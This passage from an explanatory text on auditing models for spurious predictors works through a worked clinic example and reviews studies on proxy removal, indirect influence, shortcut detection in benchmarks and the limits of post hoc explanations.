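The scanner still determines the prediction in the 32% of cases where the signs disagree, so the original model's accuracy at the new clinic is 64% + 32% × 0.10, or 67.2%. Deleting the scanner column and retraining raises this by only 1.3 points, because the new model relies on the ward code instead. Deleting both columns makes the model's accuracy the same at every clinic. The smallest set from the elimination does worst, because it lacks both of the signs that could have overridden the scanner.

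The auditor learns that the scanner's association with the diagnosis is spurious for this clinic, that the original model relies on it, and that deleting one column would not solve the problem. Removing the signal lowers accuracy by 12.8 points at the original hospital and raises it by the same amount at the new clinic. If S matches the diagnosis in a share s of cases, the original model's accuracy is 64% + 32% × s, which is more than 80% whenever s is above one half. At a clinic where the association is weaker but still holds in 70% of cases, the original model would score 86.4%, so removing the scanner and the ward code would lower accuracy by 6.4 points.

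When the scanner is uninformative, accuracy doesn't reflect all of the harm. All three models that use the signs are 80.0% accurate in that case, but a logistic regression with A, B and S is far too confident. Its log-loss is 0.650, compared with 0.374 for the model with A and B and 0.693 for always predicting 50%. An auditor who tests on data without the association should therefore check the predicted probabilities as well as accuracy.

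Without data from another clinic, the auditor can look for patients in the original data whose scanner contradicts their diagnosis:

| Model | Accuracy when S matches the diagnosis | Accuracy when S contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, S | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| A, B, P | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| A, B | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Weighting the two groups differently gives the accuracy at other clinics. The original model's accuracy at the reversed clinic is 0.10 × 96.0% + 0.90 × 64.0%, or 67.2% again. But only 50 of 500 patients would have a scanner that contradicts the diagnosis, so the 64.0% would have a standard error of nearly 7 points.

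*UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar check to screen for possible shortcuts in text classifiers. It takes texts that contain a suspicious cue but do not have the label associated with it, and tests whether the model predicts that label more often than when the cue is absent. In the example, the original model would wrongly diagnose 36% of healthy patients who had a portable scan and 4% of other healthy patients. In real data, this difference might not be due to the scanner alone, since healthy people scanned in bed may be frailer and have more symptoms. Changing only the scanner and its partners in those patients' records would help separate the two explanations. *UNMASK* likewise tests the model on altered texts after screening.

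In some fields, researchers can create test cases in which they know that only irrelevant information has changed. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the solutions' scores without changing their order doesn't affect how the algorithms behave, but it changes many of the 59 features that describe the problem.

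On the original test problems, a model with all the features had an R² of 0.85. After Tanaka and colleagues stretched the scores at random, its R² fell to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't affect had an R² of 0.45 on both the original and the stretched problems. An elimination guided by the original problems would have favoured the features that failed. The researchers could be certain that stretching had not changed the right answers, whereas such certainty is rarely possible with patients from a different hospital.

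### Removing a variable's information

After deleting a column, an auditor may want to know how much of its information the model can still get from the other columns. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a heart disease model that researchers retrained without the smoking column. SHAP and permutation importance suggested that smoking now had little influence, but a causal test found that it still had substantial influence through blood pressure and body mass index. This remaining influence isn't necessarily a fault, because blood pressure is a reasonable predictor of heart disease for both smokers and non-smokers.

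Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, developed a way to measure such effects without retraining. Their example is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes, which closely follow race in a segregated city. Race then has an indirect influence on the decisions. They count a variable as removed when it is no longer possible to predict it from the remaining columns. Their procedure changes the test data to bring this about:

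1. Group the cases by the variable to remove. If it is a number, such as age, divide it into ranges first.
2. For each of the other columns, find the distribution of its values within each group.
3. Construct a median distribution, which for two groups lies halfway between them.
4. Change the values in each group to match the median distribution, moving them as little as possible.
5. Run the unchanged model on the altered data. The loss of accuracy is the variable's indirect influence.

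For numeric predictors, this adjustment preserves each case's rank within its group. Suppose the 70th percentile of age is 74 among patients with a portable scan and 62 among the others. A patient at that percentile in either group gets an age of 68. Adler and colleagues also move the values in ten equal steps to see how accuracy changes as the information disappears.

Adler and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which one column was the row number, another was twice the row number and a third was its negative. A decision tree used only the row number. An earlier method based on shuffling detected only that column, whereas theirs gave nearly the same influence to all three. A high score from their method therefore shows that the model uses the information in a column, but the model may not use the column itself.

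Their scores also correlated only weakly with the rankings from a feature selection method on two real datasets, about income and credit. They explain that feature selection assesses predictors for future models rather than for the existing one. The method they used was a forward search, but the same reason applies to backward elimination.

The procedure's main technical limit is that it changes one column at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all the influence. Two columns that reveal the scanner only in combination would stay unchanged, because neither alone is related to it. The results can also be noisy if the model is inaccurate. On the credit data, the ranking made sense only when the researchers measured how many of the model's own predictions changed.

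A bigger problem for this kind of audit is that the procedure can remove genuine information. In the four-predictor example, the ward code is "yes" for 95% of patients with a portable scan and 5% of the others. The procedure changes both figures to 50%, as intended. But sign A is also more common among patients with a portable scan (74% against 26%), because both are correlated with the diagnosis. The procedure changes these figures to 50% as well, for both A and B. If it picks the records to change at random within each group, each sign then matches the diagnosis in 57.3% of cases. The accuracy of a model that uses only A and B would fall from 80.0% to 57.3%, so the scanner would seem to have a large influence on a model that uses neither the scanner nor its proxy.

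In the example, the auditor can avoid this by altering the other columns separately for sick and healthy patients and shuffling S across all patients. The signs then stay the same and only the ward code changes. In real data, this method would also preserve any genuine relationship between the signs and the diagnosis, but it requires enough patients whose scanner does not match their diagnosis.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) tries to keep part of a proxy instead of deleting the whole column. It tests whether a feature can act as a proxy and, if so, adjusts the feature's values until the test no longer flags it. In an experiment with artificial proxies, deleting the more predictive ones lowered the AUC by 0.042 to 0.051, so adjusting them instead could save at most that much.

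### Recent studies that use RFE

Published audits that use RFE to look for spurious predictors are hard to find. Alam and colleagues' comparison of random and grouped folds on radar scans is one of the closest. Other recent studies use RFE to shorten a list of predictors and then interpret the ones that remain.

*An explainable Recursive Feature Elimination to detect Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) reduced 80 network traffic features to 20 with an F1 above 0.90, then checked the selected features with SHAP. SHAP shows which features the model uses, but not whether they would still work on another network.

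*Predictors of guideline-concordant treatment intensification in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer* repeated RFE on many resamples to predict which patients would receive more intensive treatment. Insurance coverage for newer hormone drugs survived in every resample, and state of residence survived in 46%. Insurance coverage is probably a genuine predictor of who gets treated under the current rules. It would become misleading if a hospital used the model to decide who should be treated, or if insurers changed what they cover, but the selection frequencies would be the same in either case.

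*Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* ran RFE separately on data from New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Each run kept four of the ten screening questions, and three were the same in both countries. The paper presents this as evidence that these questions matter everywhere. Comparing populations is a good idea because an accident of data collection in one country is unlikely to recur in the other. But two random choices of four questions out of ten would share at least three about 12% of the time, so the overlap is weak evidence on its own. A stronger test would be to train the model in one country and measure its accuracy in the other.

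### Auditing a test set

Auditors can also look for spurious predictors in evaluation data. In *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined tests for AI models that answer questions about images and videos. They removed the images and videos and tried to predict the answers from what was left, using cross-validation on the test set. If the predictions are accurate, a model can score well on the test without using the visual input.

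One version of their method trains a random forest on hand-made features, such as the objects named in a question and how often each answer is correct. They calculated these frequencies only from the training folds. The other version trains a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the text.

| Test | Always giving the most common answer | Random forest | Language model before training | Language model after training |
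|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 43.1% | 75.5% | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 34.0% | 43.5% | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | – | – | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| VideoMME | – | – | 35.3% | 41.7% |

CV-Bench and VSI-Bench use templated questions, which makes features easy to extract. Brown and colleagues did not consider extracting them practical for MMMU and VideoMME, whose questions vary more.

An advantage of the random forest is that we can see which features it used. On VSI-Bench questions about the size of an object, it was right 61.4% of the time, and the average size of that type of object accounted for 96.8% of the total feature importance. Dishwashers, for instance, are nearly all about 90 cm. The object's name accounted for only 0.9%, but the average size depends entirely on the name, so this is another case where one predictor contains information from another. If the average were deleted, the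 forest could probably still learn typical sizes from the names.

Brown and colleagues therefore removed questions instead of features, deleting the most predictable ones in small batches and recalculating the scores after each batch, much as RFE does with predictors. This removed 937 of 3,056 questions. They then tested a video model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions. Without the video, its accuracy fell from 44.7% on the original questions to 32.0% on the reduced set. With the video, it fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies a similar procedure to TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give true answers. It removes pairs of answers that a classifier can tell apart by their wording.

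These audits of the data show that a shortcut is available, and the video model's results show that at least one model can learn it. To find out whether another model relies on the shortcut, an auditor would have to test that model with the pictures removed or replaced.

### When nobody has named the suspect

All five steps are easier when the spurious signal has its own column. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied image models whose users don't know what signal to look for, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They confirmed that the models relied on the signal by checking that adding it to other images switched at least 85% of the predictions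 to that class. They compared these models with normal ones that ignored all three signals.

The researchers tested three types of explanation: maps of the pixels that affect a prediction, scores for concepts that the user defines, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. When they knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, the maps usually highlighted it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for normal models that did not use it. None of the maps reliably revealed the blur.

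To imitate a user who doesn't know about the signal, they compared the explanations of spurious and normal models on images without the signal. They conclude that the explanations could not reliably reveal the problem. When the signal was a tag, this conclusion seems a little too strong for three of the four mapping methods, because their maps for the two kinds of model were only weakly or moderately similar. But a user normally has only one model, so can't make this comparison.

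The user study is more direct evidence. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a model that classifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about spurious signals gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only for people who saw the concept scores, which can be computed only for concepts that someone has already thought to define.

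Later methods try to suggest possible spurious features automatically. Zheng and colleagues keep a model fixed and look for features shared by cases that belong to different classes but that the model assigns to the same one. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur in a model's explanations and describes them in words. In its test, the data contained five deliberately added spurious sounds, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, described the other too vaguely (as a continuous sound instead of wind), and raised no false alarms. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only a few artificial signals.

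Elimination avoids part of the difficulty when the data are in a table. It tests every column, so the scanner would survive even if nobody had suspected it. But someone still has to recognise that the scanner is spurious, which is harder if the table contains only a proxy for it. Without the scanner column, the ward code would survive longest, and the auditor would have to work out why a ward code predicts disease. An image has no column for a blurred background. Masking pixels one at a time might show that the background matters, but not that the blur is the reason.

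An auditor can test the model at another hospital without first suspecting a particular predictor. At the clinic where the scanner's association is reversed, the original model's accuracy would fall from 92.8% to 67.2%, so the auditor would know that some association had failed. The auditor could then shuffle each column in turn on the new clinic's data. Shuffling either sign would lower accuracy further, to 45.0%, while shuffling the scanner would raise it to 80.0%. A predictor is strongly suspect if shuffling it raises accuracy on the new data, even if it was the most useful predictor on the old data.
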